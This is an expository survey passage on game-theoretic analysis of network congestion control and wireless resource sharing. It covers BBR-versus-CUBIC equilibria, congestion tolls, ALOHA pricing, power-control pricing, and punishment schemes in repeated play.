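If senders abandoned congestion control and always transmitted at full speed, delay and losses on a single link would be severe, but total throughput would not fall. The link would stay busy delivering packets, and senders could resend whatever was lost. Capacity is wasted only when a packet uses one link and the next link drops it.

Suppose two links can each carry 1 unit of traffic per second. User A's packets cross both links, B's only the first, and C's only the second. All three send at a rate of 1, and each link drops the excess at random. The first link lets through half of A's packets and half of B's. The second link then receives 0.5 from A and 1 from C, and lets through two thirds of each. A ends up with a throughput of 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 2/3. A sixth of the first link's capacity went to packets that the second link dropped. B could have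 used that capacity without reducing A's or C's throughput, so total throughput is 10% lower than it would have been if B had.

If the second link carried only 0.1, the total would be 44% lower than it could be. Floyd and Fall's simulation also had a narrow link behind a wide one. The loss therefore depends heavily on the order of the links. An upload crosses the slow home line first, so its excess packets never reach the rest of the network, whereas a download's excess packets cross that network before reaching the line. Slow access lines also limit the damage elsewhere, because a link 100 times as fast as each sender's own line drops nothing until more than 100 senders transmit at full speed.

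### CUBIC against BBR

Google's BBR estimates the capacity available to it at the bottleneck and the round-trip time when no queue has formed, instead of waiting for losses. In every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster for one to check for more capacity, then 25% slower for the next to drain the queue. Every ten seconds, it cuts its traffic to four packets in flight for about 200 milliseconds to measure the round-trip time without a queue.

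BBR also limits its data in transit to twice the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that fits on the path without a queue. For a 100 Mbit/s link and a 40-millisecond round trip, the BDP is 500 kilobytes. The first version of BBR mostly ignores packet loss.

A competing CUBIC sender keeps sending when BBR pauses to measure the round-trip time. Some CUBIC packets therefore remain in the queue, so BBR overestimates the round-trip time and sets its limit too high. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) models this effect. In the model, BBR's share of the link equals its share of the queue and falls as the router's buffer grows. The predicted share for one BBR connection against one CUBIC connection is 63% with a buffer of 2 BDP, 50% with 3 BDP and 34% with 10 BDP. In tests, the model's predictions were usually within 5% of BBR's actual throughput.

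Mishra and colleagues then treat the choice of algorithm as a game in which each website picks CUBIC or BBR to maximize its throughput. In their model, if all CUBIC connections back off at the same time, the BBR connections together get a fixed share s of the link, however many there are. Each BBR connection therefore gets less as more connections use BBR. CUBIC senders gain by switching when few connections use BBR, and BBR senders gain by switching back when many do. Among N connections, the equilibrium is at about s × N BBR connections.

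If the CUBIC connections back off one at a time, BBR's joint share is larger. The model gives the following equilibria for 50 connections.

| Buffer | BBR connections if CUBIC backs off together | BBR connections if CUBIC backs off one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 BDP | 31 | 37 |
| 5 BDP | 20 | 30 |
| 10 BDP | 17 | 27 |

Mishra and colleagues tested the predictions by running every mix of 50 connections ten times on links of 50 and 100 Mbit/s. The equilibria they found lay within the predicted range except when buffers were very deep. Repeated runs often gave several neighbouring equilibria, because a sender gains almost nothing by switching algorithms when the mix is near equilibrium.

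They also tested 30 connections with round trips of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds. Equilibria existed there too, and the connections that stayed with CUBIC were always those with the shortest round trips. (The paper describes running all 2ⁿ combinations, which would be over a billion. The 1,331 ways of mixing the three groups seem more likely.)

Mishra and colleagues predict from this that BBR will not fully replace CUBIC in the near future. The prediction assumes long downloads by senders who care about throughput. It also depends on buffer size, since at 1 BDP the model gives BBR the whole link and everyone would switch to it. In the experimental study *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) disagree with the prediction for part of the Internet.

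### Newer versions and newer measurements

Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, compared three versions of BBR on a shared research network, with buffers from 1 to 64 BDP. Against a single CUBIC connection they found this pattern:

| Version | Share in shallow buffers | Share in deep buffers | Losses in shallow buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 (2016) | Above fair | Below fair | High |
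| BBRv2 (2019) | Below fair | Below fair | Low |
| BBRv3 (2023) | About fair | Below fair | Low |

After a loss, BBRv3 keeps probing for capacity, whereas BBRv2 holds back. Sarpkaya and colleagues note that another team saw BBRv3 dominate CUBIC with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product. They suspect that the longer round trip in those tests, 100 milliseconds instead of 30 or 40, gave CUBIC less chance to recover between losses.

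Researchers still disagree about the accuracy of BBR models. Mishra and colleagues had dismissed an earlier model by Ware and others, reporting errors of at least 30% in shallower buffers. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that the Ware model matched BBRv1 well, with a typical error of 7 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the length of the tests, since Sarpkaya and colleagues ran connections for 1,000 seconds and Mishra and colleagues for two minutes. None of the models Sarpkaya and colleagues tested fits BBRv3 in deep buffers.

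Averages also hide changes in the shares over time. *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) shows that the shares of BBRv1 and CUBIC often oscillate. If CUBIC's window is large when BBR pauses to measure the path, the queue does not empty and BBR overestimates the round-trip time, by 34% in one experiment. BBR then sends too much for the next ten seconds, which forces CUBIC to shrink its window. At the next pause CUBIC's window is small, so BBR gets a correct estimate and sends less, and CUBIC recovers.

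In tests with ten connections and a buffer of 1.5 BDP, these swings occurred when one to five of the connections used BBR, and sharing was most unequal in those mixes. A model that solves only for a steady state cannot predict the swings. Scherrer and colleagues find that the second and third versions of BBR swing less but are somewhat less fair or slower to respond.

*TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) reports similar differences between versions of BBR. BBRv1 often exceeded 7.5 Mbit/s while CUBIC got less than 5. BBRv2 sometimes fell below 2 Mbit/s because it treated losses from the radio link as signs of congestion. BBRv3 and CUBIC alternated, with one rising towards 7.5 Mbit/s while the other fell to 2 or 3. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, found that BBRv3 and CUBIC share much more fairly when the home router runs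 FQ-CoDel, which gives connections separate queues and drops packets early when a queue persists.

### Over-use or only unequal shares?

At the mixed equilibrium of CUBIC and BBR, the link is busy and each of N connections gets about 1/N of it, just as it would if all ran the same algorithm. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1 for senders who care only about throughput. Before the mix settles, BBR senders can take much more of the capacity than CUBIC senders, but the total stays the same.

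The senders over-use the queue. In one experiment by Mishra and colleagues, ten connections shared a 100 Mbit/s link with a 40-millisecond round trip and a buffer of 2 BDP. The queueing delay hardly changed as connections switched from CUBIC to BBR, until all ten had switched. A full buffer adds 80 milliseconds to the round trip, for a total of 120. If all ten ran BBR and estimated the path correctly, BBR's limit would keep the queue to 1 BDP and the round trip to 80 milliseconds.

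Each connection would then have the same throughput as at the mixed equilibrium but less delay, which is a Pareto improvement. Throughput divided by delay would be up to 1.5 times better for everyone. But the senders would not stay there, because in the model a single sender that went back to CUBIC would get about 37% of the link instead of 10%. Its packets would also fill the queue again for everyone.

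If all traffic used BBR, the gain would depend on the version. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that BBRv1 tended to fill buffers of up to 7 BDP even without CUBIC present. They agree, though, that BBR achieves low delay only when it does not share the queue with a loss-based sender.

### How often do connections compete?

A sender's choice of congestion control algorithm (CCA) matters little to other senders if their connections rarely meet at a bottleneck. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) suggest in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that they rarely do. For two algorithms to compete, their connections must share part of a path, that part must be the bottleneck, and both must use the same queue there. Shenker worked on both this paper and the 2002 study of greedy TCP senders.

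Internet providers, they argue, have commercial reasons to prevent such meetings. Many upgrade their links to other networks before use exceeds 60–70% of capacity, and they limit each customer to the speed that the customer pays for. A household's connections could still compete on the customer's own line, but most connections are too short for congestion control to affect them, and most of the data is video, which needs only a limited rate. Even streamed video games use at most 20–30 Mbit/s, less than many home lines provide.

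As a first check, Brown and colleagues analysed 9,894 speed tests from June 2023. They dropped 5,761 that had too few data points. Of the remaining 4,133, the sending application or the receiver had limited the speed of 4,008, and another 90 appeared to use mobile networks. Only the other 35, fewer than 1%, may have competed with other traffic, and most of those had a fairly steady speed.

These filters may have removed some real competition. The researchers excluded any test whose record showed that the application or the receiver limited throughput at any time, even if the network limited it for the rest of the test. They classed a test as mobile if its round-trip time varied by 100 milliseconds or more, but a CUBIC download that fills a deep buffer on a home line can cause the same variation. They acknowledge that such data cannot settle the question. They also cite an earlier study in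 which the application, the sending machine or the receiver limited more than 60% of traffic. That supports their view for most traffic, but competition could still affect a sizeable minority.

Scherrer and colleagues argue that shared bottlenecks are realistic, giving the example of several people on a slow home line who download from different places at the same time. They do not estimate how common this is. Brown and colleagues accept that large downloads such as software updates can still compete on home lines, but say a household can easily separate its own traffic. They leave open how often connections compete on very slow links, such as those in some rural areas and developing countries.

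The paper also proposes a more direct test, in which a probe connection would keep varying its rate slightly and measure whether the other traffic on the path speeds up and slows down in response. On an emulated 48 Mbit/s link, the method distinguished long Reno and BBR downloads from a video stream, a series of short connections and traffic at a constant rate. The paper reports no results from the public Internet.

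## Prices and repeated play that reduce use

In the game with two power levels, a transmitter that switches from normal to high power gains 1 point and lowers its neighbour's payoff by 2. If the network charged 2 points for high power, switching would leave the transmitter 1 point worse off whatever its neighbour did. Both would stay at normal power, so neither would pay the charge.

### A toll on the shared queue

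The same idea works for settings that vary smoothly. The toll per unit of use equals the harm that one more unit would do to everyone else at the social optimum. Each user then weighs its own gain against the harm to others, as a planner would.

At the queue where user i gets xᵢ(m − X), one more unit of traffic lowers every other user's utility by that user's own rate. At the optimum with equal shares, each user sends m/(2N), so the other N − 1 users together lose

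t = m(N − 1)/(2N)

for each unit that user i adds. With this toll, the slope of user i's payoff is m − X − xᵢ − t. It is zero for everyone when all send (m − t)/(N + 1), which works out to m/(2N), the planner's choice. The toll also removes the equilibria in which everyone saturates the queue, because a user who pays for traffic that earns nothing does better by stopping.

Setting the optimal toll requires knowing m and N, but an approximate toll can still achieve most of the optimal welfare. With m = 1, the optimal toll is 0.45 for ten users and 0.25 for two. If ten users are charged 0.25, they reach 87% of the optimal welfare, compared with 33% without a toll. If two users are charged 0.45, they send too little but still reach 93%, compared with 89% without a toll.

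Users with different payoffs need different tolls. In the two-user game in which user 1's payoff is doubled, the planner wants user 1 to send 1/2 and user 2 to send nothing. User 2 should face a toll of 1, and user 1 should pay nothing because nobody else is sending. The best single toll is 2/3, which stops user 2 from sending but also reduces user 1's sending to 1/3. This toll achieves 89% of the optimal welfare, compared with 67% without a toll.

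### Where the money goes

At the right toll, each of the ten users gets a utility of 0.025 from the queue and pays 0.0225, which leaves 0.0025. Without the toll, each would get 0.0083. The toll triples total welfare, but the collector gets 90% of it, so the users are worse off unless they get the money back.

Refunds can weaken the toll. If the collector splits the revenue equally among ten users, each gets back a tenth of its own payments, so the toll must rise to m/2 to have the same effect as it would without refunds. Fair Share gives identical users the same incentive without payments.

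In this model, an operator who keeps the revenue and wants to maximize it would also charge m/2. The ten users would then fill 45% of the link instead of 50%. Total welfare would still be 99% of the optimum, but each user would keep only 0.002.

### A fee for each ALOHA attempt

If attempts are otherwise free, a fee of c for each one changes ALOHA users' behaviour exactly as an energy cost of c would. The symmetric equilibrium probability, 1 − c^(1/(N−1)), equals 1/N, the best common probability, if the fee is

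c = (1 − 1/N)^(N−1),

which is 0.5 for two users and 0.387 for ten. It is also exactly the harm done by an attempt. Each of the other N − 1 users would have succeeded in that slot with probability (1/N)(1 − 1/N)^(N−2), and N − 1 times this is the fee.

For the users, the fee is no better than using energy worth the same amount, since either one cancels the whole value of their packets. But the energy is lost, while the fee from ten users gives the collector 0.387 per slot, enough to return 0.039 to each user. If attempts already use energy worth 0.1, a further fee of 0.37 brings the users to the planner's probability of 0.080 and raises 0.30 per slot, which is all of the planner's net payoff.

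The fee does not remove the equilibria in which one user holds the channel, since that user would pay 0.387 per slot and keep 0.613. The symmetric equilibrium also remains unstable. *Cooperation and fairness for slotted Aloha* (2007) avoids the unequal outcomes by requiring equal access probabilities, and finds a price at which selfish users optimise the performance of the whole network.

The problem is easier to solve if users value their first packets more than later ones. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) gives user i the utility θᵢ ln(throughput), where θᵢ measures how much that user values throughput. If the user pays c times its transmission probability, its best probability is θᵢ/c, whatever the others do. Setting c to the sum of all the θs leads everyone to the planner's choice, and this price is the same for all users even when their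 θs differ.

Each user then pays θᵢ, which on this logarithmic scale lowers its utility as much as dividing its throughput by 2.72 would. Canzian and colleagues count this money as lost, so in their comparison pricing never reaches the maximum welfare. They also object that the designer has to know how payments affect users' utilities and needs a secure way to collect the money. It is unclear what to do with the money unless a profit-making company runs the network.

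*Resource Allocation Game for Wireless Networks with Queue Stability Constraints*, by Sarikaya, Alpcan and Ercetin, models users who want high throughput and short queues. The base station measures each user's throughput and calculates the transmission probabilities from these measurements, so it does not have to rely on what users report about their transmissions. It then sends each user its own price per attempt.

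The price must still be chosen carefully. Suppose two identical users each receive 0.16 packets per slot, every successful slot carries one packet, and the weight on throughput is 1. Their queues stay level at a price of 5.8, where each transmits 20% of the time, and at a price of 1.45, where each transmits 80% of the time. A base station that watched only the queues could settle on the lower price, which wastes transmissions. The higher price also meets a condition under which, as Sarikaya and colleagues prove, the users have a single equilibrium and converge to it.

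### Charging for transmit power

Goodman and Mandayam, who introduced bits per joule as a phone's utility, also proposed charging each phone in proportion to its transmit power. In *Efficient power control via pricing in wireless data networks*, Saraydar, Mandayam and Goodman (2002) let the base station broadcast one price per unit of power to every phone, and each phone then maximises its bits per joule minus the charge. They found that the phones' utilities improve, especially in a heavily loaded cell, where selfish phones also lost most in the earlier example.

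A single price does not make the equilibrium fully efficient. Le Treust and Lasaulce describe the pricing scheme as Pareto-optimal, but Saraydar and colleagues claim only a Pareto improvement. In *Pareto-Efficient and Goal-Driven Power Control in Wireless Networks*, Rasti, Sharafat and Seyfe (2009) report that even the best of the priced equilibria is not Pareto-efficient.

The right price for a phone's power depends on how strongly its signal arrives at every other receiver, how much interference each of those receivers already has, and how much power the other phones use. A phone cannot measure any of this by itself. In the two-link example studied by Bacci and colleagues, at the planner's powers, one more unit of power from transmitter 1 does 0.11 of harm and one more from transmitter 2 does 0.14, in the units of the utilities below. Bacci and colleagues charge both transmitters a single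 price of 0.12.

| | No price | Price of 0.12 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of transmitter 1 | 2.99 | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| Power of transmitter 2 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| Utility of transmitter 1, before payment | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| Utility of transmitter 2, before payment | 0.407 | 0.451 | 0.446 |

The outcome is very close to the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement. But transmitter 1 pays 0.260 of its 0.272 utility, and transmitter 2 pays 0.188. Bacci and colleagues judge the scheme by the utilities before payment, which is right only if the payments are returned or the charge is just a calculation in the phones' software. They say the main drawback is tuning the price, because the right value depends heavily on the details of the network. *Pricing and power control in a multicell wireless data network* considers prices that vary with the load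 in each cell or in the whole network.

Receivers could also tell transmitters about the harm directly. *Distributed Interference Compensation for Wireless Networks* (Huang, Berry and Honig, 2006) describes a scheme in which each receiver announces a single price, equal to the utility it would gain from one unit less interference. Each transmitter multiplies every receiver's price by the strength at which its signal arrives there, and uses the sum as the price per unit of its own power. Huang, Berry and Honig prove that, with two links and commonly used utilities such as the logarithm of the SINR, powers and prices converge from suitable starting points.

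This pricing scheme works only if users announce their prices honestly. A selfish receiver would announce a price high enough to push all the other users down to minimum power. Huang and colleagues assume that users cooperate, and suggest that manufacturers could build the algorithm into handsets so that owners cannot easily manipulate it. However, Raya and colleagues needed only an open-source driver to bypass the waiting rule in a Wi-Fi card.

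Rasti and colleagues charge for SINR instead of power. Each user's utility depends only on SINR and rises with it, so without a price everyone transmits at full power. In a single cell that is already Pareto-efficient, but phones with strong signals get far better service. With a charge proportional to SINR, each phone has a target SINR at which its marginal utility equals the price, whatever the other phones do. If its utility is ln(1 + SINR) and the price is 0.2, the target is 4. Prices can be set to give every phone the same SINR or to maximise the sum of the SINRs, which usually means that only the phone with the strongest signal transmits. In this model, prices determine which efficient outcome is reached but do not correct over-use.

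### Interference as a penalty

Instead of charging users, a network can threaten to interfere with those who transmit too often. Canzian and colleagues study an "intervention device" that monitors how often each user transmits and carries out this threat. With ten users, for example, the device could do nothing while a user's transmission probability p is at most 10%, and transmit with probability 10p − 1 when p is higher. A user who went up to 15% would then lose half of its packets and get 25% less throughput than at 10%. Nobody gains by exceeding 10%, so the device never has to transmit. If it measures transmission probabilities perfectly, the users reach the maximum welfare. Users might find ways to avoid paying a bill, but they cannot avoid the interference while they use the channel.

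Measurement errors undermine this, especially when there are many users. If the device overestimates an honest user's probability by 0.02, the rule makes it interfere in 20% of slots with ten users, but only 4% with two. Canzian and colleagues find that when the designer and the users all know about the errors, intervention is better than pricing up to a certain number of users, beyond which pricing is better. If the users do not know about the errors, intervention is better.

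### The threat of future punishment

Prices and intervention both need a central device. If the same users meet repeatedly, they can punish each other. Suppose that the two transmitters with two power levels play again after each round with probability δ. Each uses normal power as long as both have always done so, and otherwise high power from then on. A transmitter that keeps to this gets 3 in every round. One that cheats gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round. Cheating does not pay if

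δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2,

which means that they expect to play at least two rounds. The general condition has the same form: the gain from cheating once, divided by the difference between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff.

The discount factor δ can also measure patience, meaning how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now. Bacci and colleagues equate a high δ with traffic that tolerates delay. In this game, the threat of punishment fails if both transmitters know which round is the last. Neither can lose anything by using high power in the last round, so both will use it there whatever happened earlier. High power in the round before therefore brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

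In the cell with G = 64 and 20-bit packets, phones can agree to use the planner's power and to return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium if any phone cheats. A cheater would choose the power that gives it the most bits per joule while the others keep to the agreement.

| Phones | Gain from cheating for one round | Loss in every later round | Smallest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
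| 5 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 11% | 18% | 0.39 |
| 15 | 42% | 95% | 0.31 |

Crowding makes the agreement easier to sustain, because the equilibrium that serves as the punishment gets so much worse.

Users who differ may need more patience. In Bacci and colleagues' two-link example, transmitter 1 does only about 3% better with the planner's powers, and it will keep to them only if δ is at least about 0.7. Transmitter 2 needs a δ of only 0.25. Both must also know the gains of all the links to work out the planner's powers.

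The phones in Le Treust and Lasaulce's model need much less information. Each one can use its own power, channel gain and SINR to calculate the total power arriving at the base station. If the total changes, somebody has cheated. But with ten phones, the best way to cheat raises the total by only 1.4%, so the phones would have to measure it very accurately. They also cannot tell from the total who cheated, so a return to the one-shot equilibrium punishes everybody.

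*Cross-layer distributed power control* (2016) uses a harsher penalty, in which the other phones transmit at maximum power after one cheats. This can support cooperation over a fixed number of rounds, except in a final phase, when too little time is left to punish anyone and the phones play the one-shot equilibrium. But the other phones would drain their own batteries by carrying out the penalty, so a cheater may doubt that selfish phones would do it.

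Mériaux, Le Treust and colleagues (2011), in *A Stochastic Game Formulation of Energy-Efficient Power Control*, let signal strength vary from round to round. The base station recommends that the phones with the strongest signals transmit at the agreed power and that the others stay silent. The best group always consists of the k strongest phones for some k, so with ten phones the station compares ten groups instead of about a thousand. The researchers prove that if all phones face the same odds of a good signal, each has a higher average payoff than it would at the one-shot equilibrium or by always transmitting at the agreed power. A phone needs to know its own signal strength, its own SINR, and how many phones the station has selected.

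### Too many equilibria, and false alarms

Mériaux and colleagues also apply the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce can be sustained in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the others could force it down to. For the two transmitters, that means more than 2 each. Suppose that both use normal power in seven rounds out of ten, and that only transmitter 1 uses high power in the other three. They average 3.3 and 2.4, so this pattern can be an equilibrium if they are patient enough. Always using high power also remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes low use possible, but the users still have to agree on it.

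A permanent punishment is also very sensitive to mistakes. If the two transmitters wrongly conclude in 1% of rounds that somebody cheated, they average 2.92 per round instead of 3 when δ is 0.9. When δ is 0.99, they average only 2.50, because a false alarm is likely to come while many rounds still remain. Temporary punishments limit this damage but deter less.

### Wi-Fi stations that police each other

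Čagalj and colleagues designed such a temporary punishment for stations that shorten their contention windows. Every station can hear the others and measure their throughput. If one station gets clearly more than another, the station with less disrupts some of the other's packets for a time proportional to the excess, so the two end up with equal throughput over the whole period. A short window therefore brings no advantage. Unlike the phones, the stations can punish the cheater without punishing the others.

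Punishment alone does not restore efficiency. In the simulation with ten cheaters among 20 stations, nine cheaters used the efficient window of 30 and one used 10. When the station at 10 did not react to the penalties, it got 7,650 bytes per second and the other cheaters got 7,826. When it lengthened its window by 5 each time it noticed the others punishing it, all ten got about 11,500. With three such stations, at windows of 5, 10 and 15, the difference was larger. Each cheater got about 2,500 to 2,800 bytes per second when the three ignored the penalties and about 10,200 when they reacted.

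The stations also have to find the efficient window without knowing how many of them there are. They all start with a short window, and after a random delay one of them lengthens its window slightly. That station then gets less throughput than the others, so it penalises them until they do the same. Once all have equal throughput again, they repeat the process as long as the last round raised throughput by at least 10%. In the simulation with seven cheaters, they started at a window of 5 and stopped at the efficient one, 20.

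Detection is the weak point, because Wi-Fi shares the channel unevenly over short periods even when nobody cheats. In a simulation with 30 stations that all used a window of 30, one got 6% more than another. Stations that tolerate a difference of only 5% will therefore sometimes punish an honest one. A tolerance above 10%, or a measuring time of 15 seconds or more, reduces these false alarms but misses stations whose windows are only slightly too short. Windows of 20 or less are easy to detect. A station that lengthens its window too readily after a false alarm can lead the whole network to use windows that are too long.

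Throughput is also a poor test of cheating when stations differ. A station that sends longer packets gets more data through without cheating, and a station within range of two groups that cannot hear each other gets less than its share in both. Čagalj and colleagues recommend comparing the stations' waiting times in these cases. They tested the scheme only in simulations, with stations that stayed in place, could all hear each other and always had packets to send.
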